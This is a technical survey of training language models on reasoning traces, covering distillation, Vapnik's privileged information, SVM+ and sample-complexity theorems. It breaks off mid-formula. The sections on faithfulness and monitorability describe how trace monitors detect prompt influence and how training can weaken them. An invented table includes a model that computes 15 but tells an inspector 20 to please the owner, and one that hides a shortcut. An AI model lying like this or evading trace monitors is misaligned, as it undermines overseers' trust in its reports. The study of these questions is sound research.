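# Training on reasoning traces: effects on generalisation, honesty and faithfulness

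## What it means to supervise a reasoning trace

A large language model is a program that continues text by giving a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. On many problems, the model is right more often if it writes out intermediate steps before it answers. These steps are called a chain of thought, or a reasoning trace. A developer can train a model on questions and answers alone, or on the steps as well, but it is unclear what the steps add. They might teach the model a method that carries over to new problems or make its account of its own answers more truthful, or they might just be more text to copy.

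A bakery fills 4 trays with 6 rolls each and sells 9 rolls. How many rolls are left? A training set can present this problem in three forms.

| Training record | What the model in training sees | What training moves it towards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Question and answer | The question | "15" |
| Question, steps and answer | The question | "4 × 6 = 24 rolls baked. 24 − 9 = 15 rolls left. Answer: 15" |
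| Steps for a teacher only | The question (a teacher model sees the question and the worked solution) | The teacher's probabilities for each next token of the model's own attempt |

With the question-and-answer record, training raises the probability of "15" after the question. The quantity it lowers, the loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token: 1.61 if that probability was 0.2, and 0.22 once it has risen to 0.8. For a longer target the losses add up:

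loss = −[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + log p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) + …]

Here x is the question and the y's are the tokens of the target. Developers first use this next-token training on enormous amounts of general text. Using it afterwards on chosen example responses is called supervised fine-tuning.

The record with steps uses the same formula, but most of the terms in the sum now come from the steps. A model can lower its loss by a large amount by learning what worked solutions look like, without getting any better at finding 15. If that is all that happens, the trace was only an imitation target, meaning that the model learned to reproduce the text and the rest of its behaviour did not change.

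In reinforcement learning, the model writes several attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely, without using a target text. *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes the arithmetic of a common version, Group Relative Policy Optimization. Suppose six of eight attempts at the bakery problem reach the right answer, 15. Each right attempt scores 1 and each wrong one 0. Subtracting the mean (0.75) and dividing by the standard deviation (0.43) gives every token of a right attempt +0.58 and every token of a wrong one −1.73. An attempt that reaches 15 through faulty steps gets the same +0.58 as a sound one, so this is answer-only supervision, even if the model writes out its steps at length.

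In distillation, a student model learns from a teacher model's outputs or token probabilities. *Extremely Sparse Supervision Incentivizes Reasoning Ability* (2026) derives fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions as a special case. The derivation starts with the divergence between the teacher's and the student's probabilities and estimates it from the tokens the teacher wrote. Dropping the term that the student cannot affect leaves the fine-tuning loss.

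Training needs a different procedure when only the teacher sees the record. In Zhao and colleagues' method, one model acts as both student and teacher. The student sees only the question and writes an attempt. The teacher has a reference solution in its prompt and writes nothing, but assigns probabilities to the next token at every point in the student's attempt. Suppose the student begins "4 + 6". Having seen the solution, the teacher puts most of its probability after "4" on the multiplication sign, and training moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* classifies training methods by whose text receives feedback and how much feedback it receives. Fine-tuning gives feedback on every token, but the text is somebody else's. Reinforcement learning gives the student's own text a single score, while distillation on the student's own attempts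 gives feedback on every token.

### Three roles for a trace

A trace can therefore be a target to reproduce, side information for a teacher, or an object that somebody grades.

When a reasoning trace is used as a training target, its origin matters. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, list human annotators, search algorithms and other language models as the usual sources. Some developers keep only traces in which every step passes a check, while others keep any trace that ends in the right answer, so their targets may contain wrong steps. Kambhampati and colleagues also object to the name "reasoning trace" because it suggests that the text shows how the model got its answer. The objection is fair as a warning, since a trace is by definition only the text between question and answer, and whether it shows the model's reasoning has to be tested.

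As side information, the trace reaches the student only through the teacher's probabilities. The student never has to reproduce it.

Grading is the most disputed role. A developer can score the reasoning steps for correctness, brevity, politeness or style, which is usually called process supervision. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) contrast this with rewarding only the outcome, where the trace, like the model's internal activations, changes only through its help in reaching a good answer. They worry that a graded trace may reflect less faithfully how the model decides, though they grant that grading could also make models reason more safely. Even when the trace isn't scored, a reward model that favours good-looking final answers can change it if the same weights write both answer and trace.

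Vladimir Vapnik's older framework of privileged information describes learners that get help in training but must later do without it. Each training example is a triplet (x, x\*, y). *Unifying distillation and privileged information* (Lopez-Paz, Bottou and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a biopsy image x, an oncologist's report x\*, and a label y for cancerous or healthy tissue. At test time the classifier gets the image without the report. Lopez-Paz and colleagues think it would be cumbersome to train the classifier to predict the report first and then classify from both the image and the report, since writing the report is probably harder than making the yes-or-no diagnosis.

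A language model trained on traces does exactly that. At test time it writes its own x\* and then conditions on it, so the probability of an answer a is a sum over all the traces z that it might write:

p(a | x) = Σ p(z | x) · p(a | x, z)

Writing out the steps makes sense for sums about rolls, because 4 × 6 and 24 − 9 are each easier than going straight to 15. Korbak and colleagues add an architectural reason. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, information passes upward through a fixed number of layers and can return to the lower ones only through a token the model has written. A long enough calculation therefore has to go through the text. But a mistake in a self-written trace can spoil the answer, a risk that doesn't arise with an oncologist's report available only during training. The teacher-only record is closer to Vapnik's arrangement, though that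 student may also write its own trace at test time.

### What may change, and what may not

Accuracy is the easiest outcome to measure, but it depends on the test problems. Some come from the same source as the training set and differ only in details such as the numbers. Others are out-of-distribution, meaning that they differ from the training problems in some larger way. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) train small models on synthetic school problems of up to 15 operations and test them on longer ones of 20 to 23. Other studies test on a new maze layout or a new subject. Success on one kind of out-of-distribution problem is weak evidence of success on another.

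Trace validity concerns the steps: is each one correct by the rules of the task, whatever the final answer? Puduppully and colleagues can check this by program, since their problem generator records which quantities depend on which. The program verifies that each name has a definition before its first use, that each step takes exactly the prescribed inputs, that the arithmetic is right, and that the trace ends at the quantity in question. The rule about inputs is stricter than it sounds. Had the bakery also baked 6 cakes, a trace that multiplied trays by cakes would still arrive at 24 and then at 15, and it would be invalid. (The checker ignores which operation joins the inputs, so a trace can occasionally pass and still end in a wrong answer.)

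Faithfulness is the degree to which the stated reasoning reflects what determined the answer. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguished it from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. They argue that human judgment should not be used to measure faithfulness, because anyone who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's workings would not need the explanation. They also want faithfulness measured by degree rather than as all or nothing, since any readable explanation simplifies and will be inaccurate for some inputs. The distinction matters in practice because a trace can affect people's trust in an answer regardless of whether it is correct. Kambhampati and colleagues report an experiment in which people trusted both right and wrong answers more when they saw a trace beside them.

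Nobody can directly observe what determined a model's answer, so researchers measure faithfulness by proxy. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a trace helps a second model predict the first model's answers to related questions. If the second model is right 60% of the time without the trace and 72% with it, the trace has added 12 of a possible 40 percentage points, which gives a score of 30%. The paper's untrained baselines scored between 29.8% and 38.4%.

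The same paper measures monitorability separately. It adds something to the prompt that sways the answer, such as a hint of what the user would like to hear, and checks whether a monitor that reads only the trace can detect the influence. Training models to write shorter traces significantly reduced faithfulness in 11 of 15 settings, while monitorability mostly held up except under heavy compression.

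Part of the fall in faithfulness came mainly from changes in the answers rather than in the wording of the traces. For example, Olmo3-7B predicted diabetes from patient records. At first, it named glucose as the deciding factor in its traces, and its answers almost always followed glucose levels. After training, it still described raised glucose as the main risk, but its answers no longer followed glucose levels reliably, and its faithfulness score on that task fell from 76.7% to 11.8%.

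Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, argue that evidence for one property does not establish the other. They gave a jury of language models security analyses to grade, along with the code, the trace, the answer and the reference answer. The jury graded one model's analyses correctly 42% of the time, while always choosing the most common grade would have been correct 53% of the time. Disturbing a direction in that model's activations linked to spotting a vulnerability changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for random directions. This is modest evidence that the stated step had some influence on the answer, even though the jury could not reliably judge the analyses.

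*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal et al., 2025) assesses honesty by comparing what a model says with what it believes. It defines a lie as a statement that differs from the speaker's own belief and is made to get the listener to accept it. A model's "belief" here is the answer it gives consistently when nobody is pressing it to say otherwise. Whether that belief is true is a matter of accuracy, so a model can be honest but mistaken. MASK counts only outright lies, but honesty also includes, for instance, not hiding a shortcut taken during a task.

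Validity is about how the trace relates to the problem, faithfulness is about how it relates to the computation, and honesty is about how a statement relates to a belief. An invented example shows how all five outcomes can differ. Suppose four models keep count of the bakery's stock, and all four solve the tray problem correctly. The last three columns of the table refer to that problem.

| Model | Similar problems | Different problems | Valid trace | Faithful trace | Honest |
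| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knows one template: multiply, then subtract | Right | Wrong | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Writes the steps of some other problem, then the right answer | Right | Right | No | No | Yes |
| Copies the total from a packing slip in its prompt, then writes textbook steps | Right | Right, if the slip comes too | Yes | No | Yes |
| Works out 15 in its trace, notes there that the owner wants a higher figure, and tells an inspector 20 | Right | Right | Yes | Yes | No |

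Any two columns differ in at least one row. The slip-copier counts as honest only under MASK's narrow definition, because it would also answer 15 under neutral questioning. If someone asked whether it had used the slip and it said no, its last entry would change.

### Evidence that a trace did more than supply text

Improvement over the starting model is weak evidence that the reasoning steps helped. In *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026) found that much of one student's gain appeared even when its teacher had no reference solution. An experiment needs an answer-only control that uses the same problems and training method but removes the steps. If the teacher receives side information, the experiment should also include a control with no reference, since the answer alone already gives the teacher some help.

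A model trained on traces might beat the answer-only control even if the content of the traces doesn't matter, because writing any trace gives it extra computation before it answers, and it has also practised a regular format. Controls with meaningless or mismatched traces address this. Puduppully and colleagues use swapped traces and shuffled traces. Swapped traces come from another problem, in one version with the same number of operations, so they still look like orderly solutions but are unrelated to the question. Shuffled traces keep the problem's own names and numbers but scramble the tokens of the opening sentences. *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) applies the same idea to teachers, giving each one the solution to some other problem.

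This control can show that the obvious interpretation of a result is wrong. *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) found that training on mismatched traces worked about as well for mazes as training on correct ones. Kambhampati and colleagues describe a question-answering experiment in which fine-tuning on incorrect traces with correct answers outperformed fine-tuning on correct traces.

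It is hard to equalise data and compute when comparing training on answers alone with training on full traces. In the problem set of Zhang and colleagues, the teacher's reference averages 13 tokens when it holds only the answer and 4,916 when it holds the full trace. If traces of that length were fine-tuning targets, a model trained on them would see far more tokens than an answer-only model trained on the same number of problems. Matching the tokens would instead give the answer-only model far more problems. Either choice can affect the comparison, so a study has to state which it made. When training stops also matters. Zhang and colleagues found that most of one apparent gain from supervising more of each response came from comparing models at different points in training.

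The evaluation must also test something that nobody supervised. A model that writes another bakery solution after training on a thousand of them has shown that it can copy the form. A better test would be a new kind of problem, a question about what influenced its answer, or a situation that tempts it to lie, provided the training contained no examples of the right response. Sometimes a small change to the problem is enough. In the training problems of Puduppully and colleagues, the question is always about the last quantity in the chain, so a model that always computes to the end looks the same as one that picks out the steps it needs. A question about a quantity halfway along would distinguish them. In the bakery problem, for example, the question could be how many rolls there were before the sale. A model that had only learned the routine would still subtract 9.

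## Vapnik's privileged information and the support vector machine

Human students seem to need far fewer examples than any learning machine. Vapnik and Izmailov (2015), in *Learning Using Privileged Information*, attribute this to teachers, who give explanations, comparisons and metaphors along with the right answers. Vapnik had proposed in 2006 that machines could use such help too, and called the idea "learning using hidden information". Vapnik and Vashist changed "hidden" to "privileged" in *A new learning paradigm* (2009).

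The learner receives n training triplets (x, x\*, y), like the biopsy image, report and diagnosis described earlier, where the class y is +1 or −1. From a fixed set of rules, it has to choose the f(x) that will make the fewest errors on new inputs. Ordinary learning has the same goal, so x\* can only affect which rule the learner chooses.

Vapnik and Izmailov define privileged information broadly. It includes explanations of the input x, such as a pathologist's report on a biopsy image. It also includes facts that add information x lacks rather than explain it, such as complications during an operation, when the task is to predict the outcome beforehand, or exchange rates from after the moment of a forecast. Whether x lacks the information affects whether a learner can use it.

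### Why an oracle would speed up learning

Vapnik worked the idea out for the support vector machine (SVM), a method that looks for the widest gap between two classes. It describes each input by a vector z of N features and classifies it by the sign of ⟨w, z⟩ + b, a weighted sum of the features plus a constant. Training chooses w and b to minimise

½‖w‖² + C Σ ξᵢ

subject to yᵢ(⟨w, zᵢ⟩ + b) ≥ 1 − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0 for every example i.

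A small ‖w‖ gives a wide margin on both sides of the boundary. The slack ξᵢ measures how far example i falls short of the margin on its correct side. It is 0 for an example that meets the margin, between 0 and 1 for one inside the margin but on the correct side of the boundary, and above 1 for one on the wrong side. The constant C sets the penalty per unit of slack.

Vapnik's theory bounds the error rate on new examples in two cases. If the chosen rule makes no errors in training, the error rate is at most of order (h − ln η)/n. If it does make errors, the error rate is at most the training error rate plus a term of order √((h − ln η)/n). Here n is the number of training examples and h is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the set of rules is. Both bounds hold with probability 1 − η and ignore logarithmic factors.

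The rates differ because a long run without errors is strong evidence that a rule's error rate is low. A rule with a true error rate of 1% has only about a 5% chance of getting 300 examples in a row right, so 300 correct answers in a row nearly exclude it. If even the best rule errs 10% of the time, the learner has to tell a 10% rule from an 11% rule. On 300 examples, the observed error rate of a 10% rule has a standard deviation of 1.7 percentage points, which is larger than the difference between the two rules and shrinks only as 1/√n. Vapnik and Izmailov illustrate the difference in rates by comparing 320 examples with 100,000, since 1/320 is about 1/√100,000. The comparison leaves out constants and h, so it doesn't predict how many examples a particular problem needs.

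They suspect that the slow rate comes from the number of unknowns. With separable classes, the SVM uses n examples to estimate the N components of w. With overlapping classes, it must also estimate n slacks, so it always has more unknowns than examples.

Suppose, then, that an oracle supplies ξ⁰ᵢ, the slack that the best rule in the set would have on each example. The learner now minimises ½‖w‖² subject to yᵢ(⟨w, zᵢ⟩ + b) ≥ 1 − ξ⁰ᵢ, and the slacks are no longer unknown. The best rule satisfies all of these constraints, so the learner can always find a rule that does. Count a broken constraint, rather than a wrong answer, as a failure. The chosen rule then has no failures in training, and by the fast bound it will fail on new examples with a probability of order h/n. A wrong answer on a new example means either that the rule has broken the constraint or that ξ⁰ is above 1, in which case the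 best rule gets that example wrong too. So

P(error) ≤ P(ξ⁰ > 1) + a term of order (h − ln η)/n.

P(ξ⁰ > 1) is the error rate of the best rule, and more data does not reduce it. The oracle only makes the learner's error rate approach it faster.

The 1/n rate is proved only for an oracle that knows the slacks, and no real teacher does. A real teacher can supply an x\* from which a simple function estimates them. Vapnik and Izmailov cite a bound for this case from Vapnik and Vashist in which h + h\* replaces h, where h\* is the VC dimension of the slack functions. But the estimated slack function also has to converge to the best one, and in standard situations it does so at the slow rate √(h\*/n). A small h\* still helps, but for a faster rate the teacher has to choose a suitable space for x\*. Vapnik and Izmailov only "guess" that a really intelligent teacher can do this.

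### SVM+ and knowledge transfer

SVM+, the method Vapnik built on this argument, replaces the n free slacks with one function of x\*. Writing z\* for the feature vector of x\*, it minimises

½(‖w‖² + γ‖w\*‖²) + C Σ (⟨w\*, z\*ᵢ⟩ + b\*)

subject to yᵢ(⟨w, zᵢ⟩ + b) ≥ 1 − (⟨w\*, z\*ᵢ⟩ + b\*) and ⟨w\*, z\*ᵢ⟩ + b\* ≥ 0.

If a pathologist describes ten images as showing abnormal cells of unclear origin, all ten get a similar slack, so the learner no longer has to work out separately how hard each one is. The setting γ controls how simple the slack function has to be. Gavrilov (2012) points out in *SVM+* that letting γ shrink towards zero amounts to rejecting the privileged information, which brings back the ordinary SVM. SVM+ has four settings to tune, whereas the SVM has two. At test time the classifier uses only w and b.

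Vapnik and Izmailov call this mechanism similarity control. One can write the trained classifier as

f(x) = Σ αᵢ yᵢ K(xᵢ, x) + b,

where the kernel K scores how similar two inputs are and αᵢ is the influence of training example i. In an ordinary SVM, the influences depend on the labels and on the similarities between images. In SVM+ they also depend on a second kernel, K\*, which scores the similarity between reports. Two images that look alike as pixels may have very different reports, and the teacher can thus correct the student's idea of which examples belong together.

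Their other mechanism, knowledge transfer, trains a classifier on x\* alone and then breaks it into a few fragments, each a function of x\*. A regression learns to predict each fragment from x, and the final classifier takes the predicted fragments as input. Vapnik and Izmailov hope that each fragment will be easier to learn than the whole rule. Of the methods in their work, this one most resembles a language model that writes its own trace, because the student predicts something like x\* and then relies on the prediction. However, the student only has to predict the few quantities that the teacher's rule uses, not x\* itself.

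They tried knowledge transfer on aerial video, to detect targets on the ground. A wide-angle, low-resolution camera gave 15 features (x), and a narrow, high-resolution one gave 116 (x\*). They predicted each of the 116 from the 15 and trained an SVM on all of them together. The benefit grew as the training set increased from 64 to 192 examples. At 192, this method closed almost 70% of the gap in error rate between an SVM on the 15 features and one on the 116, though its error rate was still about twice that of the latter. They didn't compare it with an SVM given the outputs of 116 regressions onto meaningless targets, so some of the gain might come from having more features computed from the same 15 numbers.

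The two best-known experiments come from Vapnik and Vashist. In one, the learner assigns proteins to families from their amino-acid sequences, with each protein's three-dimensional structure as x\*. Structures are slow and difficult to obtain, so a classifier that doesn't need them would be useful. This case favours the method because human experts use the structures to construct the families.

In the other, an SVM classifies images of handwritten digits, only 10 by 10 pixels in size, as 5s or 8s. An independent expert wrote a poetic description of each digit, and the researchers coded the descriptions as 21 features, including two-part-ness (0 to 5), tilting to the right (0 to 3) and aggressiveness (0 to 2). Ding and Akoglu (2026), in *Toward Privileged Foundation Models*, summarise the results of both experiments as faster learning. Lapin, Hein and Schiele (2013), in *Learning Using Privileged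 Information*, call the digit setting idealistic because the tuning set was much larger than the training set, which held 100 digits. However, they reran the experiment 100 times and got error rates similar to the original.

### Generalised distillation

Lopez-Paz and colleagues removed the restriction to SVMs. Their generalised distillation trains a teacher f_t to predict y from x\*, records the teacher's probabilities on the training set as soft labels sᵢ, and trains a student on x to minimise the average of

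(1 − λ) ℓ(yᵢ, σ(f(xᵢ))) + λ ℓ(sᵢ, σ(f(xᵢ))), with sᵢ = σ(f_t(x\*ᵢ)/T).

σ turns scores into probabilities, and ℓ is the cross-entropy, which for a hard label is the same loss as in fine-tuning. λ sets how much the student imitates the teacher rather than fitting the true labels, and a higher temperature T makes the soft labels less extreme. A teacher given a report that expresses doubt might assign an image a 0.6 probability of being cancerous, which discourages the student from distorting its rule to fit that image.

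To argue for a gain, they assume that the student alone learns at rate 1/√n, the teacher at 1/n, and the student from the teacher at 1/n^α, with α between ½ and 1. If α is above ½ and the teacher's rule is simple and accurate, the student learns faster from the teacher than alone. They believe α is usually above ½, because a soft label contains more information than a hard one, but they don't prove it.

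Their simulations give a better idea of when to expect a gain. Each uses 50 features and 200 training examples, and the table gives percentage accuracy on 10,000 test examples.

| What x\* contains | Classifier given x\* at test | Student without teacher | Distilled student |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact distance to the boundary (the labels are noisy) | 96 | 88 | 95 |
| A noise-free copy of x | 90 | 68 | 70 |
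| The 3 features that matter, the same for all examples | 98 | 89 | 97 |
| The 3 features that matter, different for each example | 96 | 55 | 56 |

The noise-free copy is an excellent input, but it hardly helps the student, and the two-point difference isn't statistically significant. The student will always receive noisy inputs, and the clean copy contains no information about the noise. Where the relevant features change from example to example, the student's linear rule cannot express the pattern. So to help the student, x\* must contain information about how x relates to y, in a form the student can represent.

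### How much of the explanation gets through

To find out how SVM+ uses an explanation, Lapin and colleagues compared it with a weighted SVM, which replaces the common slack penalty C with a separate weight cᵢ for each example. They proved that for any SVM+ solution, some set of weights makes the weighted SVM return the same solution, apart from a possible ambiguity in the constant b. However detailed the report on an image is, its whole effect on the classifier can therefore be expressed as one number for that image.

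Some weighted SVM solutions cannot be obtained with SVM+. For example, suppose three points lie at 1, 2 and 3 on a line, with classes +, − and + and weights 4, 6 and 2. The weighted SVM finds f(x) = 3 − 2x, which misclassifies the point at 3, with a slack of 4. The unweighted average slack is 1.33 and the weighted average is 0.67. In any SVM+ solution the weighted average must be at least as large as the unweighted one, because SVM+ can only shift emphasis towards hard examples. No choice of x\* would therefore lead SVM+ to this rule.

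If one number per example is enough, people might supply it directly. Lapin and colleagues had three people rate the 100 training digits on a five-point scale from clearly one digit to clearly the other, with 16 ratings for each image, and turned the averages into weights. The ratings helped when there were few training digits and helped less when there were more. After they added copies of every digit shifted by one pixel in each direction, the SVM with these weights matched or beat the ordinary SVM and came fairly close to SVM+ with the poetic descriptions. This suggests that the descriptions helped largely by indicating how typical each digit looked. A soft label in a two-class problem is also a single number, whereas a reasoning trace used as a training target provides a target at every token.

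This does not make the weighted SVM a better method, as Lapin and colleagues say. Someone still has to find good weights, and x\* is one source of them.

### The gains under longer training and more data

In *Rethinking Knowledge Transfer in Learning Using Privileged Information*, Provodin, Katsimerou and colleagues (2024) doubt that the usual methods transfer knowledge at all. They repeated the simulation in which x\* is the exact distance to the boundary. With 200 training examples, the student without a teacher scored 0.87 and the distilled student scored 0.95. The distilled student stayed at 0.95 as the training set grew, while the student without a teacher rose to 0.92 at 500 examples, 0.94 at 1,000 and 0.95 at 2,000, where distillation no longer gave any gain.

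This objection is weaker than it looks, because Vapnik's theory predicts that the student will converge faster to the same limit, and here the teacher cut the number of examples needed by about nine-tenths. Provodin and colleagues' stronger objection is that the exact distance to the boundary is nearly the oracle's slack, and that nobody is likely to have such an x\* in practice.

Their reruns of other experiments cast more doubt on the reported gains. Lopez-Paz and colleagues had trained a teacher on full-size images of digits and a student on images shrunk to 7 by 7 pixels, and had reported a clear gain with 300 and with 500 images. They had stopped training after 50 epochs, or passes through the training data. The reruns show the gain at that point, but it disappears when all the models train for longer. The comparison at 50 epochs also favours the distilled student, because its teacher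 has already trained for 50 epochs.

TRAM, a method from Collier and colleagues, gives a network two output heads on top of shared layers. One head sees x\* and trains the shared layers, and the other learns to predict without x\*. Provodin and colleagues replaced x\* with zeros, and the network did just as well on their synthetic test, so the speed advantage came from the architecture. They also noticed that in a robot-arm experiment by Lopez-Paz and colleagues, the student improved as the teacher's labels approached zero, which is hard to explain if the teacher was transferring knowledge.

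They then tried both methods on four real datasets, averaging over ten runs. The scores for repeat buyers and heart disease are a rescaled area under the ROC curve, where random guessing scores 0 and a perfect ranking scores 100. The scores for the other datasets are accuracy in per cent.

| Dataset | Without x\* | TRAM | Distilled | Teacher, which keeps x\* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Repeat buyers | 63.13 | 62.89 | 62.88 | 73.23 |
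| Heart disease | 61.64 | 61.62 | 61.11 | 67.38 |
| Hazardous asteroids | 90.28 | 90.26 | 90.29 | 91.35 |
| Smoking and drinking | 69.05 | 66.54 | 69.09 | 73.08 |

The teacher always does better, and the students never gain more than 0.04 points. This is discouraging evidence for anyone who hopes to improve a large commercial model by adding columns that exist only in old data. It is weaker evidence about explanations, because the privileged columns were clicks and shopping-cart additions, age and income, or some of the original features, and nobody chose them to show how x relates to y. If x carries little information about them, the situation resembles the noise-free copy in the simulations. Three of the datasets also have between 90,000 and 900,000 records, so any reduction in the number of examples needed would be hard to see.

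Bokov, Schmitt and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Value of Privileged Information Using a PAC-Bayesian Approach*, separate two questions that the table answers differently: how much x\* could help a model that kept it, and how much of this survives its removal. They measure the potential by

ΔZ = log Z\* − log Z,

where Z is the average of exp(−λ · training error) over all the rules the learner might have adopted before seeing data, Z\* is the same average for rules that also use x\*, and λ here sets how strongly the data count. Let D be the average rise in training error when x\* is taken away from the rules learned with it. If ΔZ is greater than λD, the student has a better guaranteed bound on its error than a learner that never had x\*. A better bound doesn't ensure a lower error, however.

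In tests with 8 and with 50 training examples, ΔZ closely followed the actual gain, with a correlation of 0.91 in the 8-example test. But in both tests the models with and without x\* share the same parameters, so nothing has to be relearned when x\* is removed, and that relearning is the step where Provodin and colleagues found failures.

### Privileged information in foundation models

Ding and Akoglu apply the idea to tabular foundation models, which are transformers that read a whole table as a prompt and make predictions about new rows without further training. Developers pretrain these models on synthetic tables and normally discard the program that generated each table. Ding and Akoglu instead encode the program as extra tokens, which serve as x\*. A second component learns to predict these tokens from the table, and its predictions gradually replace the true tokens during training.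 At test time the model has only the predicted tokens, much as in Vapnik and Izmailov's knowledge transfer.

They pretrained a ten-layer model to detect outliers. On new tables from the same five kinds of generator, it learned faster than a model without x\* and finished with better scores. On 57 real datasets, the privileged model after 650 epochs did not differ significantly from the ordinary one after 920 (p = 0.30), nor did it after 700 epochs differ significantly from the ordinary one after 1,050 (p = 0.12). Taken at face value, that saves about 30% of the epochs, although the lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that the models are equal.

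This answers the objections only in part. Synthetic tables are unlimited, so the gain is not an artefact of a tiny training set. Extra tokens alone don't explain it either, because embedding the programs with two off-the-shelf language models brought no benefit. This also shows that the content of x\* was not enough without a suitable encoding. Giving each table the program of some other table would be a stricter control, like the swapped traces in the previous section. The objection about longer training still stands for the real datasets, because there the privileged model reaches the same result sooner, and the epoch count excludes the earlier training of the program encoder. The main theorems don't settle the matter, since they compare the best model that receives x\* with the best that doesn't, so they describe the potential gain from x\* and not how much of it remains once x\* is removed.

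The setting also suits the method unusually well, because the program determines how the data arise, the developers have it for every table, and the model can partly infer it from the rows. Few teachers can offer such an x\*. *PG-SFT* (2026) cites recent findings that a teacher that sees the solution can bias a student language model's solutions or suppress its self-correction, and that more privileged information is not necessarily better.

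## Theorems on how many examples a trace saves

A language model trained on traces has to write its own trace at test time, one token after another, and Vapnik's bounds do not cover that. Joshi, Vardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought*, reduced the process to a problem simple enough for exact theorems. Their model uses a next-token rule f, which takes any string of tokens and returns one token. The rule runs on the prompt, appends its output, and runs again on the longer string, for T rounds in total. The last token is the answer, and the T − 1 tokens before it are the trace.

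The learner knows a class of possible rules, and one of them, the true rule, produced all the training data. With answer-only supervision, the learner sees each prompt and the last token of the chain, while with trace supervision it sees the whole chain. In both cases, it is tested only on predicting the last token for a new prompt from the same source. The theorems are about sample complexity, the number of training examples the learner needs to get its error rate down to ε with probability at least 1 − δ.

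The same rule runs in every round, just as a transformer uses the same weights for every token. If each round had its own rule, the learner would have to find T rules, and the number of examples needed would grow in proportion to T even with full traces.

### Does a longer chain need more examples?

Joshi and colleagues prove that (2/ε)(log |F| + log 1/δ) examples are enough for a finite class of |F| rules, with or without traces, however long the chain is. The length makes no difference because a class of a thousand rules, for example, gives at most a thousand ways of turning prompts into answers.

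Most classes of interest are infinite because their rules have adjustable weights, so their size has to be measured by something like the VC dimension from Vapnik's bounds. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs to which the class can give every possible combination of yes and no. For example, suppose each rule in a class answers yes to every number above some threshold and no to the rest. The class can give either answer for the number 3, depending on the threshold. But no threshold gives yes for a smaller number and no for a larger one, such as 3 and 7, so the VC dimension is 1. If a class can label 50 inputs in every possible way, the answers to 49 of them are no evidence about the last, so a learner needs many examples when the VC dimension is high.

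For rules with two possible tokens and VC dimension d, Joshi and colleagues show that the number of examples needed grows at most in proportion to d × T when learning from answers alone, and to d × log T when learning from traces. They also show that linear growth in T is sometimes unavoidable with answers alone. For every d and T, there is a class of rules on which any learner given fewer than dT/2 answers has at least an 80% chance of an error rate of 25% or more.

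Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*, give a simple class that explains the linear growth. Each rule has a secret infinite sequence of bits. If the string so far matches the start of the sequence, the rule outputs the next bit, and otherwise it outputs 0. This class has VC dimension only 1. Let T be 100, let the prompts be strings of 1 to 100 zeros, all equally likely, and let the secret sequence start with 100 zeros. From a prompt of k zeros, the hundredth new token is bit k + 100 of the sequence. The answers to the 100 prompts are therefore bits 101 to 200, which can take any values.

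An answer gives the learner only one of those bits. After 50 examples, at least half the prompts are still new to the learner, and its guesses on them will be wrong about half the time. But a trace that starts from 60 zeros contains bits 61 to 160, which include the answers to all prompts of up to 60 zeros. After 50 traces, the learner can answer every prompt up to the longest it has seen, and on average fewer than 2% of prompts are longer than that.

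Hanneke and colleagues can produce almost any rate of growth between constant and linear by allowing 1s only at certain positions in the secret sequence. If the permitted positions are 1, 2, 5, 10, 17 and so on, each one more than a square, the VC dimension of the answers grows as √T, so it is 10 rather than 100 for chains of 100 tokens. They also prove that no single number describing a class, such as its VC dimension, can both identify the classes with slower than linear growth and give a useful bound for them. The number of extra examples needed without traces therefore depends on details of the class.

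Hanneke and colleagues proved a bound for learning with traces that does not depend on T, but it includes an extra factor that can be exponentially larger than d. *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Learning Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* (Li, 2026) removes that factor. It shows that learning to write a whole chain without a wrong token takes no more examples, up to a constant factor, than learning to predict one next token. Li's learner is impractically slow because, for every test prompt, it has to consider all the chains that the class could produce on that prompt and on the training prompts.

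A practical method followed in November, in *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* (Altabaa, Lafferty and Montasser, 2026). It trains several rules on random resamples of the data and takes their vote on each token. A single rule that fits all the training chains may err at any of the T steps of a new one, and for some classes this multiplies the number of examples needed by a factor of log T. The vote is wrong only if at least half the rules err at the same step. For chains of 1,000 tokens and δ = 0.05, the method needs 16 rules. It matches Li's optimal rate when there are two possible tokens, and is within a factor of the logarithm of the vocabulary size when there are more.

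Traces also save computing time. A chain of T tokens splits into T examples, each pairing a string with its correct next token. If an algorithm can quickly find a rule that fits such examples, it can learn quickly from traces. A learner given only the answers doesn't know which strings the rule was applied to after the first step. Joshi and colleagues show that learning can then be intractable even when the next-token problem is easy.

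### How much one trace rules out

Joshi and colleagues find no gain from traces for finite classes because they bound the probability of an error anywhere in the chain, which is at least as large as the probability of a wrong answer. But a rule that gives wrong answers on 1% of inputs may well produce wrong traces on half of all inputs, and a learner that sees the traces can discard that rule after a handful of examples.

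Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty (2025), in *CoT Information*, measure this effect. Their model is more general, since a rule h can be any function that returns a trace and an answer for each input x. Call the true rule h\*. The CoT information at error level ε is

I(ε) = the smallest value of −log P[h and h\* agree on both trace and answer],

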